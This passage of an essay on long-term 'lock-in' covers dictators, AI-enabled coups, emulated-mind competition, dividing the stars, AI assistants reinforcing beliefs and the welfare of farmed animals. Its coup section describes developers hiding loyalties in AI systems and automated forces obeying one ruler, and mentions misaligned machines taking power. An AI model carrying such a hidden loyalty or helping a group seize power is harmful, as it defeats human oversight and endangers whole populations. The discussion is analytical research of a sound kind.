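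A regime can also outlive its ruler. Stalin's death changed how the Soviet Union treated its people, but the party ruled for another 38 years. *When Dictators Die* finds that most leadership transitions open opportunities for regime change, but that a dictator's death in office usually leaves the system in place. Eleven of the 55 dictators in power when it was written were 69 or older, and its findings give little reason to expect democracy to follow them. Caplan's emphasis on succession therefore explains changes in policy better than it explains the survival of one-party rule. The end of mass killing still mattered a great deal to people who had lived under Stalin, even without elections.

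Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medicine and better methods of staying in power are possible explanations.

### Stalin in every post

MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. Stalin could then have made as many copies as he wanted and put one in every seat of the Politburo, every police job and every military command. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

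The copies would solve the problem of succession, since Stalin would never leave. They would also replace the human lieutenants whom Sandberg identifies as the main danger to a dictator. His estimate of four extra years does not apply here, because he changed only how rulers age and left them surrounded by ambitious people.

But an exact copy of Stalin might be a bad subordinate. The copies could work together if he wanted a communist world, since they would all want the same thing. But if he wanted power for himself, each copy would want it for itself, and the one commanding the Moscow garrison might see no reason to obey the one in the Kremlin. They would also know exactly how suspicious and ruthless the others were. The copies could also become less alike over time, since one serving as a general would have different experiences from one serving as a police chief.

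A careful dictator would therefore probably prefer AI systems that wanted *him* to rule, and would keep them loyal with the same resets and supervision that could protect a constitution. MacAskill also thinks the dictator could design subjects who approved of the regime. The case of Stalin's copies is useful mainly for showing that a dictator no longer needs other people once machines can do their jobs.

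### Lock-in escape velocity

Few dictators would begin with all of this technology. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* gives an idea of how long autocracies would last without it. The study uses past regimes to estimate how likely a country is to move between points on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). It then simulates 100,000 regimes that start at −10, half of which reach the democratic side of the scale within about 69 years. If the chance of this change were constant, only about 1 autocracy in 23,000 would last a thousand years.

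MacAskill argues that a ruler's risk of losing power need not be constant, because a ruler can use one period of security to prepare for a longer one. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They spend those years making it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use the 20 years to develop the means to hold on for another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

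Whether a world dictatorship could be permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose that the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage, and that each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the risk per stage halves each time, the chance of never losing power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If it stays at 10% per stage, they will certainly lose power eventually.

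| Stages completed | Years in power | Still in power if the risk halves | Still in power if the risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81% | 35% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 81% | 12% |

In the halving case, the regime faces nearly all of its danger at the beginning, so opponents who fail to remove the leaders in the first few decades will probably never do so. The last column is also worrying. The regime there is certain to lose power eventually, but because the stages keep getting longer, it still has a 12% chance of lasting over ten million years.

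Even to keep the risk per stage constant, the leaders must halve their *yearly* risk at each new stage. This becomes impossible if the yearly risk from some danger never falls below a certain level, however well the regime controls its population. The numbers illustrate what escape velocity requires, but they are not evidence that any real government could achieve it.

Building up security gradually also makes it easier to start, because the leaders would not need all the technology at first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest the leaders might simply want to survive a period of very fast change. Once they had paid for surveillance and for machines to enforce their decisions, extending that stability by a few centuries might cost little more.

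The leaders would find reasons to stay in power. MacAskill observes that keeping power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and that giving it up can seem reckless. A liberal government would fear a later fascist takeover, and a fascist one would fear liberals or communists. Long lifespans would add a selfish motive, since the leaders would enjoy the benefits themselves. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology for permanent rule, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start on a path to such rule.

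### Taking power with AI

A dictator has to gain power before entrenching it, and since 2025 researchers have studied how a small group might use AI to seize power. One of the main works is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work that coups have needed people for. A head of state might command automated forces that obeyed nobody else, or a developer might hide a loyalty to himself in AI systems that an army later bought. A few people might also have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

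One objection is that the people defending a government would have AI too. They could search for hidden loyalties, require military systems to refuse illegal orders, and divide control among several institutions. These defences would work best when nobody has a large lead, which is also when a coup is least likely to succeed anyway. The plotters would also need AI that reliably obeyed them. If alignment is hard, a plot to install a dictator could put misaligned machines in power instead.

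A successful coup would still give its leaders control of only one country. *Stable totalitarianism* argues that a lasting regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself, which would involve several unlikely steps. If there were four independent steps, each with a 1 in 5 chance, the overall chance would be 1 in 625. But the steps are probably related, because a group with AI good enough to take over a great power would have a better chance of defeating other countries and suppressing revolts. If success at the first step raised the chance of each later one to 1 in 2, the overall chance would be 1 in 40.

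Caplan recalls in Econlib (2008) that he put the probability of a world totalitarian government lasting a thousand years at 5%. He adds that, of all the dangers in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war gives him pause, and he warns against world government as a cure for the others. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a much lower probability, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure comes from a record of comparable events, since no government has ever ruled the world.

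### What a world dictator might do

MacAskill expects a world dictator to be worse than a randomly chosen person, because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a ruler might torture enemies for entertainment, and if the victims were immortal and resources unlimited, this could continue for a very long time. Most other people might live quite comfortably, because the dictator would have no particular reason to hurt them.

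A dictatorship would also lose the benefits of trade between people with different moral views. Suppose one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people, while another cares mainly that nobody is ever tortured. They could agree to settle the galaxies and ban torture everywhere, which would give both groups most of what they wanted. Even a small group could win such a ban if the others had to give up little. Under a dictator who cared about neither goal, neither group would have anything to bargain with.

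A dictator's takeover would not necessarily fix the future. MacAskill allows that the ruler might reflect at length and come to better values, or give up power altogether. But he considers serious reflection less likely than in an open society, because moral progress often depends on having to answer people who disagree, which a dictator never has to do. Even a ruler who sincerely planned to step down would have to choose a successor or a new system, and would have an excuse to delay as long as every alternative carried some risk of a worse ruler.

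## Lock-in that nobody chooses

A constitution enforced by machines and a world dictatorship both require someone who wants to lock in the future. But a civilisation can also become locked in without anyone wanting it, because each person responds sensibly to what the others are doing. In Arthur's model, the buyers create a monopoly that none of them intended. Something similar could happen on a much larger scale through competition between minds that run as software, the division of outer space, and perhaps language models that learn from their users and influence them in turn.

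### Competition between copied minds

Evolution has produced beings who play, fall in love and make music, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that it might not keep producing beings at least as worthwhile. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, and the activities that make human lives good may have spread only because they were useful in past conditions. Art, jokes and dancing may have helped our ancestors show off their health and intelligence to possible mates and allies. If minds ran as software, an employer could test their abilities directly. A mind that worked all the time would then earn more than one that stopped to dance, and could pay for more copies of itself.

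In Bostrom's other scenario, human minds running on computers start to outsource tasks to specialised software, beginning with simple ones like arithmetic. Each replacement makes business sense. In the end, a rich and technically brilliant civilisation may consist only of a network of unconscious modules, with nobody to experience it. This could happen only if unconscious modules can do everything useful that conscious minds do, and nobody knows whether they can. The scenario without leisure does not need that assumption.

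Robin Hanson studies the same kind of competition in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), and views it much more favorably. He assumes that people learn to emulate human brains cheaply before they build other AI of human ability. He calls the emulations "ems", and anyone with a spare computer can make another by copying a file.

Suppose an em accountant earns $50 an hour, and the computer that runs her costs $2 an hour, including electricity. Whoever runs another copy of her gains $48 an hour, so people make more copies. As the number of accountants grows, the remaining work is worth less, and the wage falls to $30, then to $10. Another copy is still profitable as long as the wage is above $2. The accountant could refuse to let anyone copy her for less than $10 an hour, and this would work if nobody else were as good. But once an equally good accountant offers to work for $9, the two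 will underbid each other until the wage is close to $2. It cannot stay below that, because running them would lose money.

The wage must also repay the cost of training. If training costs $1 million, ten copies who each work 10,000 hours must earn an extra $10 an hour. If there are a million copies, each needs only an extra hundredth of a cent an hour. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete.

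Hanson expects that by the time 1,000 people have become ems and engineers know 1,000 useful small changes to make to em minds, nearly all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Econlib calls this theory a colossal failure for biological humans in recent centuries, but accepts that it would finally hold for ems.

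Copying would also speed up growth. Today, businesses can add machines faster than the population can add workers, so each extra machine contributes less. An essay in Angle Journal (2015) argues that ems would remove this limit, because their numbers could grow as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based on how long factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment and how much growth sped up in earlier eras. At one doubling every three weeks, the economy would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year. A post on Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence needed to support even monthly doubling. But wages would fall even if his estimate is wrong, as long as ems multiply faster than output grows.

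An em who dislikes these terms can do very little about them alone. Suppose two groups of copies start at the same size. One works all the time and spends everything above subsistence on new copies. The other takes half its time off and grows at half the rate. By the time the first group has doubled 20 times, it has grown about a million-fold and the second about a thousand-fold. The group with leisure now makes up about a thousandth of the population, although nobody has harmed it or wanted its share to shrink. If hardware becomes scarce, the first group can also outbid it for the computers it runs on. An employer who pays generously has the same problem, because competitors who pay less can charge less.

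### Would these lives be worth living?

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They might work 12 hours a day, but they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and they would spend their free time in very comfortable virtual worlds. He argues that productive people are happier, and that the em world does well on the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find their lives worth living. Most humans before industry also lived on subsistence wages, so anyone who thinks such poverty alone makes a life not worth living would have to say the same of most people in history.

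Some features of this world are harder to accept. Most ems would be temporary copies that end after a short task, often within a day. Hanson expects them to see this as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, rather than as death. He thinks slavery would be possible but barely profitable, since a free em would cost little more than a slave. He also expects most ems to fear having their minds stolen, because a thief could torture or enslave the copy.

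The earlier essay *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) predicts that selection would leave mostly ems that value life even when it is hard or short. Their wanting to live would then be weak evidence about how well their lives go, since they would want to live whatever their lives were like. Another post on Econlib (2016) asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Copying mostly such people would bring Hanson's world much closer to Bostrom's.

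Hanson thinks brains are too complex for anyone to redesign very much. He thinks ems might lose some of their interest in art, sex or parenting, but would probably keep all the major human capacities. This is his main disagreement with Bostrom. Competition can only select among people roughly like us if minds are hard to redesign, but it could change them far more if they can be split into replaceable modules.

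Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, although a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human and so experience each year as a thousand. Even on his account, then, em society would not be locked in, but the competition could outlast it and continue to select minds under whatever technology came next.

Hanson does not claim much certainty. He expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall (quoted in Slate Star Codex, *Book Review*, 2016). One assumption, that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, now looks doubtful. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, whereas language models went from barely coherent in 2019 to outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions (MacAskill and Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,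 2025).

The wage argument applies to any AI that can do a person's job, not only to brain scans, because people could copy that AI too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AGI workers could multiply much faster than the physical capital they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require enormous planning and a slow permitting process. With so many workers sharing so little equipment, an extra worker would add very little, and human wages could fall below what people need to live. People who owned capital could still be rich. Hanson expects humans in the em era to live rather like retirees, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth but rapidly growing wealth in total, though this would not help anyone who owned nothing.

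### Stopping the competition

A power strong enough to set rules for everyone could stop this process. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level a "singleton", which could be a democratic world government or a tyranny. He argues that under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could preserve the kinds of beings we care about. Such a policy would change which traits selection favors. For example, a world government could tax minds that only work and use the money to support minds that also rest and play. In the case of the two groups, a tax that halved the first group's growth rate would keep their shares equal while it lasted.

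Rules that covered only part of the world would do much less. Hanson agrees that minimum wage laws could raise the wages of ems, but an employer could run the same ems in a city without such a law. Global limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. But he also thinks ems would make strong central rulers more feasible, because a ruler could run faster than everyone else. A government that could stop the competition might therefore also be able to make its own rule permanent.

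The coordination would also have to happen early. If minds that did nothing but work already owned most of the economy, they would have the most influence over any agreement and little reason to accept one.

### Dividing up the stars

Rivalry could also end in a permanent division of territory. A situation is defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill notes that past defence-dominant periods were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers developed ways to overcome them. But if defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no new weapon would ever change this, and whoever held territory at that point could keep it indefinitely.

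MacAskill thinks widespread space settlement might lead to this kind of lock-in. If nobody can capture an occupied star system, the initial division of systems could permanently fix each group's share of power. One possible rule is first possession, under which whoever reaches a system first keeps it. This would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, perhaps far out of proportion to their lead. If everyone's probes travel at close to the speed of light, those that leave a year later also arrive a year later at every star, so a country with a one-year lead could take almost every system.

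An auction would let more groups take part, but the richest could buy the most. A country with 60% of the world's wealth might buy about 60% of the stars, which would make its economic lead in one decade permanent. A formal allocation could correct for wealth, but somebody would have to choose the formula. Equal shares per country would give Iceland as much as India. Equal shares per person would have the same problem with digital copies as equal votes. Owners might later trade or give away some of their star systems, but what they had to trade would still depend on the original division.

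A permanent order can arise even if nobody wants one. Each settler may want only a few stars, but the order is permanent because nobody can take those stars away.

The energy needed to start is small compared with the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider sending a 1 kg probe to each of the roughly 10 billion galaxies that people could ever reach. At 99% of the speed of light, an object of mass *m* has a kinetic energy of about 6.1*mc*², or 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules for 1 kg. Ten billion probes would therefore need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it produces that much in about 14 seconds. The probes would carry information and machinery for building an industry on arrival, rather than living people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 2 grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold maps of the brain connections of a million people, with room to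 spare.

This comparison makes settlement sound easier than it is. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so all the sunlight that reaches it would take about 1,000 years to supply the same energy. Settlers would first need a vast industry in space. The calculation also ignores energy lost during launch and the problem of slowing the probes down on arrival. Nobody has built a machine that can create a whole industry from raw materials, let alone one that weighs a kilogram.

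Defence-dominance between stars is also speculative. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard discussion of it, and they note that popular portrayals of interstellar war tend to favour the attacker. They think distance would make attacks require more resources and give settlers less reason to attack. They also suggest that defenders could surround a star system with dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. An attacker could presumably slow down first, but that would give the defenders more time to prepare.

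A temporary lead has had lasting effects on Earth. Russia increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of its present power to that territory. But this is a long advantage rather than a permanent one. Russia's system of government collapsed in 1917 and again in 1991, when much of the territory became independent.

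An international agreement could replace a race for the stars with a division that more people accept. It would have to be in force before the first launch, because a probe already travelling at almost the speed of light would be hard to catch. If ownership became permanent, each owner could decide how the inhabitants of its star systems lived, and neighbours who objected could not stop it by force.

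### People and their AI assistants

Language models already learn from what people write, and people already read and reuse what the models produce. This feedback can be observed today, unlike an economy of ems or a settled galaxy. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that it could work like an echo chamber. A model learns what its users believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from what they write next. Popular beliefs could become more firmly established this way, whether or not they were true. Qiu and colleagues describe this process mathematically and simulate it with language models.

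For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. They measured the diversity of concepts in these conversations and tested whether it changed when OpenAI released new model versions. Diversity fell suddenly after new releases and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicted.

This is evidence that conversations became less varied, but only weak evidence of an echo chamber. A new version may attract different users, or existing users may start using it for different tasks, such as programming. Either would change the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. The conversations also cover only about a year, far too short a period to show that the lost variety will never return.

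*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that hold on to their users' past values. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, and represents each person's values as 60 numbers. Circumstances keep changing, and so do the values that suit them best. At every step, each person's values move slightly towards the ones that suit the circumstances, towards the average of their neighbours' values and towards the assistant's picture of that person, with a small random change added. The assistant then updates its picture, but it is always somewhat out of date.

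The equations give a delay of (*a* + *u*)/(*u* × *w*) steps for one person with no neighbours whose circumstances change steadily. Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is the fraction by which the assistant corrects its picture at each step, and *w* is how quickly the person learns from circumstances. With the default values of *a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the delay is 40 steps. It would be 20 with no pull from the assistant. The table shows how the delay depends on the assistant when *w* stays at 0.05.

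| Strength of the assistant's pull | Delay if it corrects 10% per step | Delay if it corrects 50% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 40 steps |

A strong pull from an assistant that learns slowly therefore does the most damage. People stay behind for as long as circumstances keep changing, but the length of the delay stays constant. In one simulation, circumstances change suddenly at step 30, and people under a strong pull of 0.5 are still far behind when the simulation ends at step 150. Tomašev and colleagues describe these people as trapped, but their equations imply that they are adapting slowly and are not permanently locked in. With the default settings, about 37% of the original gap would remain at step 150, and only about 2% after another 380 steps.

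The delay could also affect institutions. In an extended version of the model, circumstances depend partly on what people value, so people who lag behind also slow change in society, though they never stop it. If institutions respond as quickly as people learn, society changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce, even when the assistants have no pull. It changes at a third of that pace at the default pull, and at a seventh at a pull of 0.5.

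Tomašev and colleagues used no data from real people, and nobody in their simulations is born or dies, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen over several generations. They also assume that new norms are worth adapting to. They acknowledge that if a society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that kept people close to their earlier values might be protective. AI also doesn't always reinforce what people already think. Costello and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

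AI could also reduce people's influence without changing their values. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, organisations that replace people may do better than those that don't, and all of them will have less reason to consider what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition might make this happen whether or not it leaves people better off in the long run. The main objection is that people would notice and could respond. If AI systems do what their users want, people could ask them where the process is leading and use their help to negotiate laws against it, while voters and shareholders still have the power to act. This is a good reply if the problem is ignorance,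 but a weaker one if the problem is competition, because a firm or country that understands the danger may still lose to rivals if it acts alone.

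## Industrial animal farming

Nobody planned industrial animal farming as a whole. Farmers who kept more animals in less space could sell meat, eggs and milk more cheaply, and their competitors had to follow or leave the business. The practice spread mostly in the twentieth century, while human lives were improving faster than ever. The last two centuries are therefore a real example of a trajectory on which most people's lives improve while severe suffering grows among farmed animals.

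### Human progress since 1800

In 1800, about 43% of newborns died before their fifth birthday, according to Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016). By 2024 the figure was 3.7%, as the World Health Organization reports in *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026). Life expectancy was about 30 years in 1800, according to *Rising life expectancy*, and 73 years in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*.

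The share of people living in poverty has fallen just as dramatically. The World Bank study *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) estimates that 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950 and about 10% do today. But the number of extremely poor people is about the same as it was two centuries ago. *Global extreme poverty* (Moatsos) puts it at 757 million in 1820, and the United Nations' *No poverty* puts it at 826 million in 2026. The two use different poverty lines, so the comparison is rough. Since the population grew from about one billion to over eight billion, almost all of the growth has been in the number of people who are not extremely poor.

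This progress has slowed. Since 2015, child mortality has fallen less than half as fast as in the previous 15 years. Mahler calculates that extreme poverty would rise to about 15% by 2050 if each country continued on its current path, partly because populations are growing fastest where poverty is highest.

### How many animals people farm

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. These figures come from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which draws on data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came next, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

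Fish are harder to count because the FAO reports them by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) divided the tonnage of each species by its typical weight at slaughter. They estimate that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), nine times as many as in 1990. Farmed production of aquatic animals, including shrimp and shellfish, has since passed 100 million tonnes a year, according to FAO figures reported in Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026).

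Anthis and Anthis, in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (2019), estimate that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms, or about 23 billion land animals and perhaps 111 billion fish at any moment. Both shares are uncertain because the land animal share relies on an older source with an unclear method, and the fish share assumes that nearly all fish farming is intensive. Our World in Data, in *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023), still considers three-quarters reasonable for land animals, since better data put the share in the United States at 99%.

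Many of these animals live in crowded sheds and never go outdoors. Farmers commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic, and usually take calves from their mothers soon after birth. Farmed fish suffer from disease, lice and aggression, and most die by suffocating in air or in a slurry of ice.

### When does the balance turn negative?

In *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) claims that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. If so, the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Whether the claim is true depends on how many animals are farmed, how much each one counts morally and how bad their lives are.

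Suppose we score every life from −10 to +10, where −10 is as bad as life can be for that species, +10 is as good as it can be, and 0 is neither good nor bad. A weight then converts an animal's score into human units. A weight of 0.1 means that the animal's best and worst experiences are a tenth as intense as ours. On the total view, the balance at any moment is

(number of people × their average score) + (number of animals × weight × their average score).

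If eight billion people have an average score of +5, the human total is +40 billion. If the 23 billion factory-farmed land animals have an average score of −5, their total is −115 billion times the weight. The combined total is negative if the weight exceeds 40/115, or about 0.35. Including 111 billion fish with the same weight and score lowers this threshold to 0.06. The table shows the weight at which the combined total changes sign for different scores. It excludes all animals outside factory farms.

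| Average score of the animals | Land animals only | Land animals and fish |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| −5 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| −10 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

If the average score were above zero, no weight would make the balance negative, and more farming would improve it. Nobody has a reliable way to find the zero point. Baum and colleagues' test does not help, because hens cannot tell us whether they would rather be unconscious.

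The number of fish matters nearly as much. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 39 to 216 billion are alive at any time. With a score of −5, the balance turns negative at a weight of 0.13 for the low estimate and 0.03 for the high one.

It also matters whether one counts animals alive or animals killed. People slaughter nearly three times as many land animals in a year as are alive at any moment, because most chickens die before they are two months old. The number alive is the right one for measuring suffering over time. But someone who thinks each death is itself a serious loss would also count the killings, and would have to consider wild fish. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) puts the yearly catch at 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish.

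MacAskill's claim is about gains over time, so we must also choose whether to count population growth as a gain. Suppose the average human score was +1 in 1800, when there were a billion people. The human total has then risen from 1 billion to 40 billion, mostly because there are more people. If we count only the improvement in the lives of today's eight billion people over an average score of +1, the gain is 32 billion. Farming land animals would cancel this gain at a weight of 0.28, or 0.05 if fish are included.

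Many people also think that preventing suffering matters more than creating an equal amount of happiness. In unpublished work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods. For land animals with a score of −5, this would lower the weight at which the balance turns negative from 0.35 to between 0.03 and 0.09.

A person who rejects aggregation would not do this sum. They might instead compare one hen's life in a cage with what one customer gains from cheaper eggs. If the hen's complaint is stronger, the practice is wrong however many customers there are, but this does not imply that the world as a whole has become worse.

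### How much does a chicken count?

The best-known attempt to estimate these weights is a project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, led by Bob Fischer, who also edited a book on it, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The researchers compared species by their "welfare range", the difference between the best and worst experiences an animal can have. This can't be measured directly, so they looked for evidence of dozens of traits that might be related to it, such as play, learning from pain, or behaviour that resembles anxiety. They then combined the evidence under several models and reduced each result in proportion to the chance that the species is not conscious.

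Their central estimates, with humans at 1, were about 0.5 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.09 for carp. If every factory-farmed land animal had the weight of a chicken and a score of −5, together they would contribute about −38 billion, nearly cancelling the +40 billion for humans. Including fish at the weight of carp would add another −49 billion and make the total clearly negative.

These estimates are very uncertain. The range for chickens was about 0.002 to 0.87, wide enough to support either conclusion. Critics also question the method, because nobody has shown that an animal with more of the listed traits feels pain more intensely. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If intensity of experience were proportional to the number of neurons, a chicken's weight would be about 0.003, and the suffering of land animals would be less than 1% of the human side.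 But there is little evidence for that assumption either, and people do not generally think that humans with larger brains feel more pain.

Another objection is that the weights measure only how intensely animals feel. Fischer's team assumed that well-being consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that equal amounts of it matter equally in any species. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), argues that animals have a lower moral status than people, so the same amount of suffering matters less in a chicken than in a person. On his view, a chicken's final weight could be well below 0.33 even if Rethink Priorities is right about what chickens feel. I think there is too much uncertainty to be confident about the overall balance, although farmed animals would be negligible only if their weight were very low.

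### Why the practice persists

Factory farming has some of the increasing returns that Arthur found in markets for technology. Breeders have spent decades developing chickens that grow quickly indoors, and feed mills and slaughterhouses are set up to feed and process them in huge numbers. A new kind of protein starts out expensive because it lacks comparable development and infrastructure. A farmer who has just borrowed money for a shed that will last 20 years also has a strong reason to oppose a law that would make the shed useless.

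Most customers never see the sheds, and they may keep buying out of habit even when they have doubts. In a 2015 Gallup poll, about a third of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people, but only around one in twenty are vegetarian. The Humane League's *Eight Factory Farming Facts You Need to Know* criticizes "ag-gag" laws for making undercover investigations of farms a crime. The League is a campaign group, but several American states have passed such laws, though courts have struck some of them down.

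Mood and colleagues found that 70–72% of farmed fish have no legal welfare protection at slaughter, and that fewer than 1% have protection written specifically for fish. Researchers have published settings for stunning fish automatically, but only for species that make up less than a quarter of farmed fish.

The victims cannot do anything about this themselves, whereas workers can strike, voters can remove a government, and customers can buy from somebody else. Economic growth has helped people partly because others gain by trading with them. Farmed animals cannot bargain, so growth gives nobody a similar reason to treat them better.

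### What has changed

Animals have gained some protection where enough people cared about them. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012. In 2018, Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, including eggs from other states. The British government promised in December 2025 to move away from the remaining hen cages and from the crates that confine sows with their piglets. But the European Commission missed its 2023 deadline for proposing a wider ban on cages. In July 2025, the American government sued California, claiming that the state's rules raised the price of eggs.

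Cage bans also affect only a small share of farmed animals. Anthis and Anthis estimate that laying hens are about 5% of farmed animals, while chickens raised for meat are 12% and fish are 78%. A ban can still leave hens indoors in crowded barns. In the balance above, a ban would raise the score of some animals without reducing their number.

Meat substitutes could reduce the number of farmed animals, but their progress has been mixed. In 2025, American regulators cleared cell-grown salmon for sale, while Texas banned the sale of cell-grown meat for two years. American sales of plant-based meat have fallen for several years. People are also eating more chicken. A cow yields as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, so someone who switches from beef to chicken to help the climate may cause many more animals to suffer.

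Faunalytics reports a few encouraging trends. The number of land animals slaughtered is growing more slowly than before, and Europe is slaughtering fewer cows. The catch of wild fish is flat or falling, but growth in fish farming has far more than offset this.

Industrial farming is therefore entrenched, or difficult and slow to change, but it is not locked in, because very different outcomes still have a real chance. Cheap substitutes could end it within decades, or a richer world could farm several times as many animals for centuries. Either outcome could become locked in later. A machine-enforced constitution that treated animals as property could make industrial farming permanent. Settlers could also take it to other planets, where the suffering might far exceed any on Earth.

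### Was the end of slavery inevitable?

People who expect wealth and reflection to end factory farming often point to the abolition of slavery. Slavery existed in most large societies for thousands of years and had religious, legal and philosophical defenders. Yet Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery in law, did so in 1981.

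In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery could easily not have happened, and that a world with today's technology could still have legal slavery. He stresses the role of a small number of Quakers, who first persuaded their own community to give up slaves and then helped to start a public campaign. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this by making the British anxious about the moral reputation of their empire, which they could restore by opposing the slave trade. If the American colonies had remained in the empire, their slave owners would also have strengthened the opposition to abolition.

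The main economic alternative comes from the historian Eric Williams, who argues in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition served powerful interests because the sugar colonies were in decline and British industry no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher disputes this in *Econocide* (1977), finding that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. The government also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. In the American South, slave prices were near their peak just before the Civil War.

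Drescher's evidence is a serious problem for the claim that slavery ended because it became unprofitable. But economic growth could have made abolition likely in another way. As Britain industrialised, a growing share of its voters and politicians earned their income from sources other than slavery, so they could oppose it at little cost to themselves. If this is right, cheap substitutes for meat might make people more willing to ban factory farms, even while the farms remained profitable.

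Other historians think that moral change or resistance would probably have ended slavery anyway. Thomas Haskell (1985) argues that trade taught people to keep long-term promises and to think about the distant effects of their actions, which made them feel responsible for the suffering of strangers. Enslaved people in Haiti began a revolt in 1791 that destroyed the richest slave colony in the world, and a large uprising in Jamaica came less than two years before Britain's 1833 abolition law. Vermont, Pennsylvania and revolutionary France all acted against slavery between 1777 and 1794, which suggests that the causes went beyond one British campaign. However, these places were not independent of each other, because reformers read the same pamphlets, and Britain later used treaties and its navy to press other countries into ending the slave trade.

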